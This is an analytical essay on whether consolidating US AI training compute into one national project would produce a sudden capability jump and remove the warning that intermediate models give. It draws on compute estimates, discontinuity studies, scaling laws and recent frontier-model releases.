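# Consolidated compute, sudden capability jumps and the loss of warning

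## Training compute and what consolidating it would change

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and each generation has taken more computing power than the last. Several US companies compete to do this, each with chips it owns or rents. If the government brought those chips under one authority, a single project could train a model with far more computing power than any one company could use alone, perhaps ten times more than anyone has used before. Some people fear that capabilities would then jump abruptly, skipping the intermediate models whose test results and accidents would have shown what was coming. Others reply that domestic rivalry makes developers hurry, and that a single project without it could scale up more carefully.

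The worry rests on five premises:

1. Pooling permits a tenfold run, meaning a training run that uses about ten times the compute of the largest earlier run.
2. Ten times the compute gives a sudden gain in capability.
3. The project skips the intermediate models: finished models whose training compute lies between that of the old frontier (the most capable models in existence until then) and that of the new run.
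4. Those intermediate models would have given warning, through alarming test results or through accidents small enough to recover from.
5. Developers, governments or the public would have acted on the warning.

The conclusion that consolidation is dangerous because it removes warning depends on all five premises. Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2, because a project that can take a tenfold step can still take two smaller ones. Much of the dispute is about whether it would. Premise 5 is needed because losing a warning does no harm if everyone would have ignored it. Premise 1 is largely arithmetic, but explaining it requires defining some terms.

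### What goes into a training run

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers write these totals in a short notation in which 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI.

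The total compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the time they run, and the fraction of their top speed they reach in practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second at the usual precision, so if the chips reach 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 4e25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the model. Consolidated compute, meaning the chips of several companies under one authority that can assign them to one training run, increases the number of chips but does not by itself change the other three quantities.

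In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and other data. Post-training then turns this model into a usable assistant or agent. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Throughout training, developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which they can test before the run ends.

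Algorithms also improve, so developers get more out of the same chips each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A run with ten times the FLOP and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. A government project that merged the companies' research teams as well as their chips might combine techniques that each company now keeps secret. Its effective compute could then increase by much more than its FLOP.

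Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about twenty months, even without a government project. Using consolidated compute for a run ten times larger than the previous largest would deliver that growth in a single step.

### How large a pooled run could be

The idea of such a project has had some official backing since 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a race for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

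Neither the commission's phrase nor Wright's specifies what the project would consist of. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, describe a project that the US government starts, that consolidates the private sector's compute, and that receives about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at their peaks. They concluded in July 2025 that such a project could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times larger than the largest run they knew of at the time, which used about 4e26 FLOP to train xAI's Grok 3.

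Berg and Ho's headline figure lies between two estimates. The first assumes that the government spends $244 billion in each of three years, which is about 0.8 per cent of current US output, the share that Apollo took at its peak. It also assumes that a fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, and that each year's chips deliver 1.3 times as many operations per dollar as the previous year's. Using all of those chips for a 100-day run gives 1.2e29 FLOP. The second estimate extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to project how many chips American companies were likely to buy anyway. The result is hardware equivalent to 27 million H100s, which gives 3e29 FLOP if all of it is used for one run of 100 days.

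Accounting for electricity did not change Berg and Ho's answer much. They put the demand at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City draws on average, and assumed the hardest case, with all the chips at one site. The 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that utilities already planned to install in 2027 would still cover it, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to direct power to the site. The project might not need a single site, because Epoch AI's 2024 study found that developers could probably spread one run over data centres in several regions, with power a bigger obstacle than the connections between them.

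In a footnote, Berg and Ho give the number that is more useful for the argument about warning. If the project gets no extra power and puts the same fraction of its chips into its largest run as companies do now, pooling alone would multiply the compute of the largest project by four to five. They equate this with about a year of ordinary scaling, which is consistent with fourfold growth a year.

A little algebra shows why the gain stops there. Let *T* be the computing power of all the AI chips in the country, *s* the share of it that the largest company holds, *f* the fraction of its holding that the company gives to its largest run, and *t* the length of the run. The training compute of that run is then

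*T* × *s* × *f* × *t*.

Consolidation raises *s*, the largest company's share of total compute, to 1 and so multiplies the training run's compute by 1/*s*. For a gain of four to five times, the largest company must hold between a fifth and a quarter of the total. If it holds more, the gain is smaller. Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that the leading company might control a third of the power capacity of AI data centres by 2030, in which case pooling would only triple its compute.

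A training run with ten times the compute therefore needs another factor of 2 to 2.5 beyond what pooling provides. That factor can come from any of the three remaining quantities.

- **A larger share of the pool for one run (*f*).** Companies also need chips to serve customers and to run experiments, and a government project could cut both back. If companies now give 30 per cent of their chips to the largest run and the project gives 70 per cent, that closes the gap. The room for this depends on a number that outsiders do not know well. Epoch AI thought a company might commit as much as 80 per cent when a large run starts, and from there even the whole pool adds only a quarter.
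- **A longer run (*t*).** A run of 200 to 250 days in place of 100 would do it. Epoch AI considered runs of two to nine months plausible and doubted that developers would go beyond a year, since better algorithms would arrive while the chips were still busy with the old ones.
- **More chips (*T*).** New public money could enlarge the pool beyond what companies would have bought. Berg and Ho noted that a surge in demand would also push up the price of chips, so that doubling the budget would probably less than double the pool.

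By the same algebra, most of the factor of 500 is growth that Berg and Ho expected even without the project. At fourfold a year, the largest run grows by a factor of about 32 in the two and a half years between their article and the end of 2027. The project adds a further factor of about 16, equivalent to two more years of growth. Pooling accounts for a factor of four to five of that, which leaves a factor of three or four. Little of this remainder can come from extra spending, because Berg and Ho found that their Apollo-sized budget roughly matched what the market was on course to spend. It seems to come from the assumption that every chip in the pool works on one run for 100 days, with none serving customers or running experiments. The estimate of 2e29 FLOP is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a planned size for the run.

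Berg and Ho neither recommended nor predicted a national project. They pointed out that one might come about in wartime, for example during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia would be less likely to supply all the chips. They also noted that developers usually need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. The second route, however, depends on chips that companies buy for their own purposes, so a government that decided late could still consolidate them. Premise 1 therefore holds with a qualification. Pooling would make a tenfold run possible, but somebody would also have to decide to spend much more, run much longer, or give most of the country's AI chips to one model.

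### What the US government had done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government project pooling the companies' chips to train a frontier model was publicly known. The US government was much more involved with the companies than a year earlier, but in other ways.

The Genesis Mission comes nearest to pooling. Companies contribute compute to it, but its purpose is scientific research. The Department of Energy has led it since an executive order of late 2025 that drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that the country spends on research each year. The mission's resources go to 297 projects in fields from energy to biology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has promised $2.5 billion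 in compute, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The agencies' commitments amount to about 2 per cent of one year of the Apollo-sized budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. Both chambers of Congress also turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

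The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, covers companies' own safety controls, and each company keeps its own chips and decides on its own training runs. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Six technology leaders signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, and submit to outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The original text had no penalties or timetable. On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed some deadlines, including the end of December for an external auditor and the end of January 2027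 for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, described a body without statutory authority or budget, whose job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the public. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days to answer how the government should handle the technology. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Stan, in *Super Intelligence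 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, noted that one of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies report breaches and other incidents to the government. The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November to coordinate law enforcement.

State ownership remains a proposal. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). The three companies would still have separate chips and training programmes unless the government also used its shareholder votes to merge them. Ackerman (2026) argued for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an opinion article of 30 October.

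The companies have asked for legal limits on development. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, government power to block training runs, and a 60- to 90-day pause before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. On the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Both proposals depend on a sequence of models, each close enough to the last that testers can learn something about the next. A project that went straight to a tenfold run would break that sequence.

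## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

Premise 2 is that ten times the compute gives a sudden gain in capability. Four things can jump. Compute jumps when a developer trains a model with far more FLOP than anyone has used before. Measured capability jumps when test scores rise far above their earlier trend. A model's effect in the world jumps when it does something, useful or harmful, that earlier models did too badly to matter. Outsiders' knowledge jumps when governments, rivals and the public suddenly learn about abilities that the developer may have watched growing for months.

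Any of these can happen without the others. A company that trains a series of models in private and releases only the last one surprises outsiders, although its own engineers saw steady progress. Even then, outsiders may not learn all the details. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic withheld the details of a research advance when it described its model Mythos Preview in 2026, but shared more of them with external reviewers.

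Progress can also be very fast without a jump. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature had gained 6 points a year. When Epoch AI tried different curves on the data since 2023, the best fit on three of its four measures was a pair of straight lines, one for each type of model. The second line starts a step above the first, which is a jump, and its slope is two to three times steeper, which is fast continuous progress. Other upward-bending curves also fitted each individual measure well, so it is unclear how much of the gain came as a step.

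### Years of progress in one advance

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivers at once. It divides the improvement over the last record by the usual yearly gain, then subtracts the years since that record. For example, if the record was set at 600 units five years ago, progress had run at two units a year, and a new device reaches 800, the device delivers 100 years of progress in five years. That is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate, and one of a hundred or more large.

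The group examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and chose them because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Of these, 18 had no jump of ten years or more, and only ten events clearly produced a jump of over a century. Even so, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the project, that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. Neither of the two AI trends in the set, chess programs and image recognition, had a jump of ten years. The most striking chess result was four years ahead of the trend.

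The entry most relevant to a national AI project is the atomic bomb. In energy released per unit of weight, it was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives. Grace listed the Manhattan Project's spending among the possible reasons, along with a newly discovered physical process and a chain reaction that does not work below a critical mass. A training run ten times larger would also require heavy spending, but it would use a familiar method. For the comparison to hold, training would need something like a critical mass. Researchers make roughly that claim when they describe particular skills as emergent abilities, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

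### A tenfold run in years of trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, up from fourfold in its 2024 estimate. Dividing the logarithm of a jump in compute by the logarithm of the yearly growth gives the number of years of growth the jump represents. A run with ten times the compute therefore represents log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4 years. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold, which changes the result by only a few months.

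| Size of run, relative to the largest earlier run | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.2 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 500 times | 4.5 years | 3.9 years | 3.5 years |

These figures are upper limits, because AI Impacts subtracts the time since the last record. If the largest earlier run ended six months ago, a tenfold run is 0.9 years ahead of trend at the central growth rate. With the same subtraction, Berg and Ho's 500-fold run at the end of 2027 is about 1.4 years ahead.

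A jump counts as even a moderate discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would take a training run nearly ten million times larger than the last, and no pool of chips comes close to supporting one. Measured by compute, a run ten times larger than the last is an ordinary step that arrives early.

The step is smaller still when measured against overall progress, because algorithms improve as well as compute. Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a year of overall AI progress is equivalent to increasing effective compute about 15-fold. A run with ten times the FLOP and unchanged algorithms would then deliver log 10 / log 15 of a year's progress, or about ten months. If Epoch AI's index rises as steadily with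 effective compute as it has with time, that is about 12 points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025.

Ten years of progress may be too high a threshold for a field that moves this quickly. If the threshold is two years of overall progress, Greenblatt's rate of 15 times per year implies a 225-fold gain in effective compute. A training run with ten times the compute would reach that only if the project's algorithms also became about 22 times more efficient, far more than the threefold gain in the earlier example.

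The weakness of measuring jumps in years of progress is that it compares an advance only with its own field's past. In a slow-moving field, a modest improvement can count as a century of progress. In AI, a model could go from harmless to dangerous with a year's worth of progress at the usual rate, and this would barely count as a discontinuity. The worry about a tenfold larger training run must therefore rest on something else, possibly that the steps go by too quickly for outsiders to study each one. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 set successive records within about seven months, and outsiders could study each model before the next arrived. At the current rate, companies would need about seventeen months to grow their runs tenfold, whereas a pooled project could do it in one run of 100 days.

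The other possibility is that ability rises unevenly with compute. Greenblatt guessed, with "huge error bars", that ten times the effective compute improves a model by slightly more than one standard deviation of human ability within a profession, while also making it faster and cheaper to run. In a profession of two million people, a gain of one standard deviation takes someone from about the 50,000th best to the 2,700th, and a second takes them to the 63rd. When he worked from the correlation between brain size and IQ instead, he got two to six standard deviations. The best practitioner is about five standard deviations above the average, so at the high end a single training run with ten times the effective compute could take a model from average to best.

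### Reasons to expect an exception

A steeper relation between compute and ability is one of several reasons AI might depart from the usual pattern of technology. AI Impacts reviewed these arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) and found none of them convincing, but called the question open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.)

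The argument for sudden jumps most relevant to consolidation is based on the human brain. If humans differ from other apes mainly in brain size but achieve far more, extra hardware might bring outsized gains to AI too. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, and that people may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than individual intelligence. It also argued that if more hardware helped that much, developers would already be using as much as they could get, so a jump would require a sudden opportunity to use much more. AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect that, but consolidation would be one. The hardware objection is therefore weaker for a pooled project than for an ordinary company, though pooling alone raises compute only four to five times.

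Others point out that a developer can run a huge number of copies of a model once it is trained. AI Impacts answered that this is true of all software, and that each new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that was also running in many copies. Copying can therefore amplify a jump but cannot create one. After a tenfold run, however, the gap between the new model and the one it replaces would be larger than usual, so copying would amplify a larger jump.

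AI systems might also speed up research on AI, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. AI Impacts noted that this would strictly be accelerating progress and not a discontinuity, although it could look like one from outside. It doubted that the loop would run unusually fast, since most feedback loops do not. People disagree about the evidence so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that Anthropic's researchers put their average productivity gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold, up from a median of twofold with an earlier model in February 2026. He doubted that the gain was so large, partly because METR, a research organisation, had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Greenblatt estimated the gain at about 1.6-fold.

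### Gradual gains that cross a threshold

Steady improvement can still produce a sudden change if nothing useful happens below a certain level. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they had no effect on the speed of crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace calculated that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The 1919 jump was larger because it included sixteen years of improvements to aeroplanes.

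She found the same pattern in the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, and concluded that someone who followed rocket speeds could have foreseen it. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean. People who watched only aircraft records would have had no such warning.

AI Impacts objected to arguments of this kind. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. Bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts cited nuclear weapons as a supporting case, since they were not obviously more cost-effective than ordinary explosives.

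The objection is reasonable for economic value but much weaker for danger. Nuclear weapons transformed war even though they were expensive. A training run ten times larger that cost ten times as much might be a poor investment and still produce a model that could do serious damage.

AI Impacts also doubted that matching human ability is a threshold. People vary widely in skill, and a machine that beats them at one task may lose at another. AI is therefore unlikely to overtake people in general at a single moment, though there could still be thresholds in particular tasks.

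### Two invented cases

Suppose that breaking into a well-defended computer network takes 100 steps in a row, that one mistake ends the attempt, and that every tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error rate per step to a tenth. (Real error rates may not fall so regularly.) The chance of completing the attack is then the success rate per step raised to the power of 100.

| Compute, relative to the old frontier | Success on each step | Success on all 100 steps |
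|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | practically zero |
| 1 | 97% | 5% |
| 3.2 | 99.05% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 74% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 97% |

The error rate falls smoothly, and AI Impacts would find no discontinuity in it, but the practical effect is very uneven. The tenfold increase in compute up to the old frontier achieves almost nothing, the next takes the attack from rarely working to usually working, and the one after that adds relatively little. What outsiders know depends on which models developers train and test. A developer that first trained a model with 3.2 times the compute of the old frontier would see the attack succeed in 39 per cent of attempts. One that went straight to ten times the compute would see the success rate go from 5 to 74 per cent. As with the missile, someone who knew the number of steps and how the error rate falls with compute could have predicted the 74 per cent, but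 for real attacks nobody knows either with any precision.

The threshold is sharp only if failure has serious consequences. An attacker who could try 20 times without alerting anyone would already have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success at the old model's 5 per cent success rate. Reliability matters most when a failed attempt exposes the attacker or, in ordinary work, when a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

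Suppose the best model's score on an exam has risen by two points a year to 30 out of 100, and a year later a new model scores 80. At the old rate, the 50-point gain would have taken 25 years, so the discontinuity is 24 years, well inside AI Impacts' moderate range. But the marking program accepts answers in only one format, and the new model is the first to use it consistently. The new model knows no more than the old one, and nothing changes in the world. AI Impacts tries to avoid such cases by concentrating on natural measures of things that people want, and by checking whether a result clearly departs from a well-established trend.

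Real test results are rarely so misleading, but they depend on the choice of test and baseline. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?*, a separate analysis of public data, puts the model at most a few weeks ahead on cybersecurity, a month or two ahead on many of the better tests, and about three months ahead on one programming test. The writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not that of the industry, because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and had now moved narrowly in front. Mowshowitz noted that Greenblatt disputes whether Naam's comparison is meaningful. These estimates range from a few weeks to seven months ahead of trend. At Greenblatt's rate, a run with ten times the compute and unchanged algorithms would be no more than ten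 months ahead, only slightly outside that range.

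## What much larger training runs have brought so far

The estimate that a training run with ten times the compute would put a model about ten months ahead of trend assumes that average ability rises steadily with compute. Companies have increased their training compute at least tenfold several times since 2019, so their results can be used to test that assumption.

### Scaling laws

During pre-training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. If the model gave the correct fragment a probability of *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*. A probability of 50 per cent means a loss of 0.69, and certainty means zero. Part of the average loss is unavoidable, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The rest, the reducible loss, falls in a regular way as compute rises. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural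 Scaling Laws*, give the usual formula:

*L*(*C*) = *α* × *C*^(−*β*)

Here *L* is the reducible loss, *C* is the training compute, *α* sets the starting level, and *β* is a small positive number that determines how quickly the loss falls. Multiplying *C* by ten multiplies *L* by 10^(−*β*), so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss.

Suppose that *β* is 0.15 and that, at 1e24 FLOP, the reducible and unavoidable losses are both 1.00. (These numbers are invented.)

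| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 1e25 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 18% |
| 1e26 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 1e27 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 26% |

A developer that goes straight from 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP reaches the same loss as one that trains a 1e26 model in between. Developers can estimate *α* and *β* from small runs and calculate the loss of a large run before starting it. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute.

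The formula describes an average over a lot of text. Hu and colleagues point out that scores on single tasks can rise, level off or even fall as models grow, so a smooth average can hide an ability that appears abruptly. Loss is also hard to translate into usefulness, so comparisons of finished models rely on tests.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index is based on a formula in which a model of capability *c* should on average score 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))) on a test of difficulty *d*, where *a* measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates *a*, *c* and *d* together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same gain on the index can raise scores by very different amounts on two tests of equal difficulty. A rise from 140 to 150 should take a model from 25 to 72 per cent on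 ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the calculation uses no information about time or compute, so any regular rise in the index with either is not built into the method.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

These are the main cases in which a company greatly enlarged its training runs, with the best available figures.

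| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | about 100 times GPT-2 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | about 10 times GPT-3.5 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 15 times Grok 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 to 2e26 | 3 to 10 times GPT-4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | undisclosed | 10 times Grok 3, in reinforcement learning only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | perhaps 1e27 | perhaps 7 times Claude Opus 4 |
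| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | undisclosed | OpenAI's largest run at the time |

Until GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT than for the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the missing last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 63 per cent. GPT-3 scored 76 per cent, and 86 per cent when its prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples surprised many researchers more than its score.

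Gains between models released years apart come partly from better methods, so crediting them all to compute exaggerates its effect. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that GPT-2 had cost around $100,000 to train in 2019 and that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had just trained an equivalent model for about $700.

GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, so the hundredfold increase between them was about what fivefold annual growth would give. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, lay between the two. On a simulated bar exam, OpenAI placed GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth of human candidates and GPT-4 around the top tenth. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, that is a gain of about 2.6 standard deviations, more than twice Greenblatt's central guess for a tenfold increase in effective compute. Critics argued that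 OpenAI's choice of comparison group inflated GPT-4's ranking. Even if the gain was smaller, this case shows that a step in line with the scaling laws can take a model from failing an exam to passing it comfortably.

### Grok 3 and GPT-4.5

The closest precedent for a tenfold jump in training compute is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training used 4.6e26 FLOP, about nine times the largest earlier estimate on its list, 5e25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Yet Grok 3 did not set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 had set the record two months earlier, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the next model to beat it.

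xAI was a young company catching up with more experienced rivals, so it may have needed the extra compute to make up for weaker methods. A pooled project would probably get more from the same increase, because it would have the leading companies' researchers. Grok 3 does show that a run nine times larger than any before it can leave the frontier where it was.

GPT-4.5 followed ten days later, and its size is harder to establish. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company had aimed for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters of chips, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* also puts the increase over GPT-4 at about tenfold. But Epoch AI estimates 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's total.

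Epoch AI inferred that estimate from GPT-4.5's test scores, using a curve fitted to models of known size. On such models, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average and could be off by a factor of five. Because the estimate comes from the scores, using it to judge whether GPT-4.5 scored as well as its size should have allowed would be circular. If OpenAI did use ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 scored like a model about a third of its size, a gap within the method's error.

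Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, allow a fairer check. Meta released them all within eight months in 2024, so better algorithms explain little of the difference between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a curve to their scores and used it to project from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored as well as the curve predicted or slightly better.

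The model was still a disappointment. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and ten times as much for output. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Pre-training had brought roughly the predicted gain, but Anthropic had found a cheaper way to get a larger gain in coding, the area that mattered commercially.

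### Jumps that came from a new method

The two largest steps between record holders on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not come from larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 142 for o1 in December 2024. Most of that gain came in the last few months, when OpenAI's o1-preview beat the previous record by 5.9 points in September 2024 and o1 then beat o1-preview by 6.1. (OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, and editions of the index differ on which of them held the record.) The sizes of these steps are uncertain, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model can be seven points wide, as it is for Gemini 3 Pro.

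These were the first reasoning models. OpenAI trained them through reinforcement learning and has not disclosed how much compute it used. Epoch AI cannot infer the amount from their scores, because reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer. It thinks o1-mini probably took less than 1e25 FLOP to train, under half of GPT-4's total, because the model is small. So the step in September 2024 came from a new training method, and at least one of the models behind it was smaller than its predecessors.

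Epoch AI estimates that the new method let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. A developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. In 2024 Sevilla put the growth in compute at fourfold a year and the gain from algorithms at threefold, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes log 10 / log 12, or about 0.93 years. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year on the index, so the tenfold increase is worth about 5.6 points, close to the 5.9 that o1-preview achieved.

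The current rate of progress suggests a gain of 12 points for a tenfold run, but part of that rate comes from developers expanding reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base. A pooled project that put all its extra compute into pre-training might therefore gain only about 6 points, and would need to expand reinforcement learning as well to get 12.

The best model was often not the one trained with the most compute. GPT-5 was the best model available when it appeared in August 2025, but Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had kept multiplying its compute by 100 with each generation. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, although the largest runs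 were growing fivefold a year.

xAI tested the opposite approach with Grok 4 in July 2025. It said that it had used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for Grok 3's reasoning version, which brought reinforcement learning up to roughly the scale of pre-training. The whole model cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI. Its gain over the previous record on the index, if it had one, was smaller than o1-preview's. By 2025, ten times more reinforcement learning was buying less than the method's first appearance had.

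The period in which this expansion took little compute was also ending. Post-training used to take about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, so two tenfold increases would make the two equal. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could make such an increase every four months, and it expected that pace to last little more than a year. After that, expanding reinforcement learning takes as much compute as expanding pre-training, and ten times the total compute allows a tenfold increase in each.

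### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the recent model hardest to reconcile with the view that progress is smooth. Anthropic cited the model's "large increase in capabilities" when it decided in April 2026 to restrict access to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found it well above the earlier trend on cyber tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's claims, called it close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both could be right, because the index averages over many fields and the institute's finding covers only cyber tasks.

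Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Since both companies' models beat the old trend, part of the apparent jump may be a general acceleration. Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people tested different versions. An early checkpoint scored close to GPT-5.5 and the April version scored far higher, so much of the lead appeared between those two versions.

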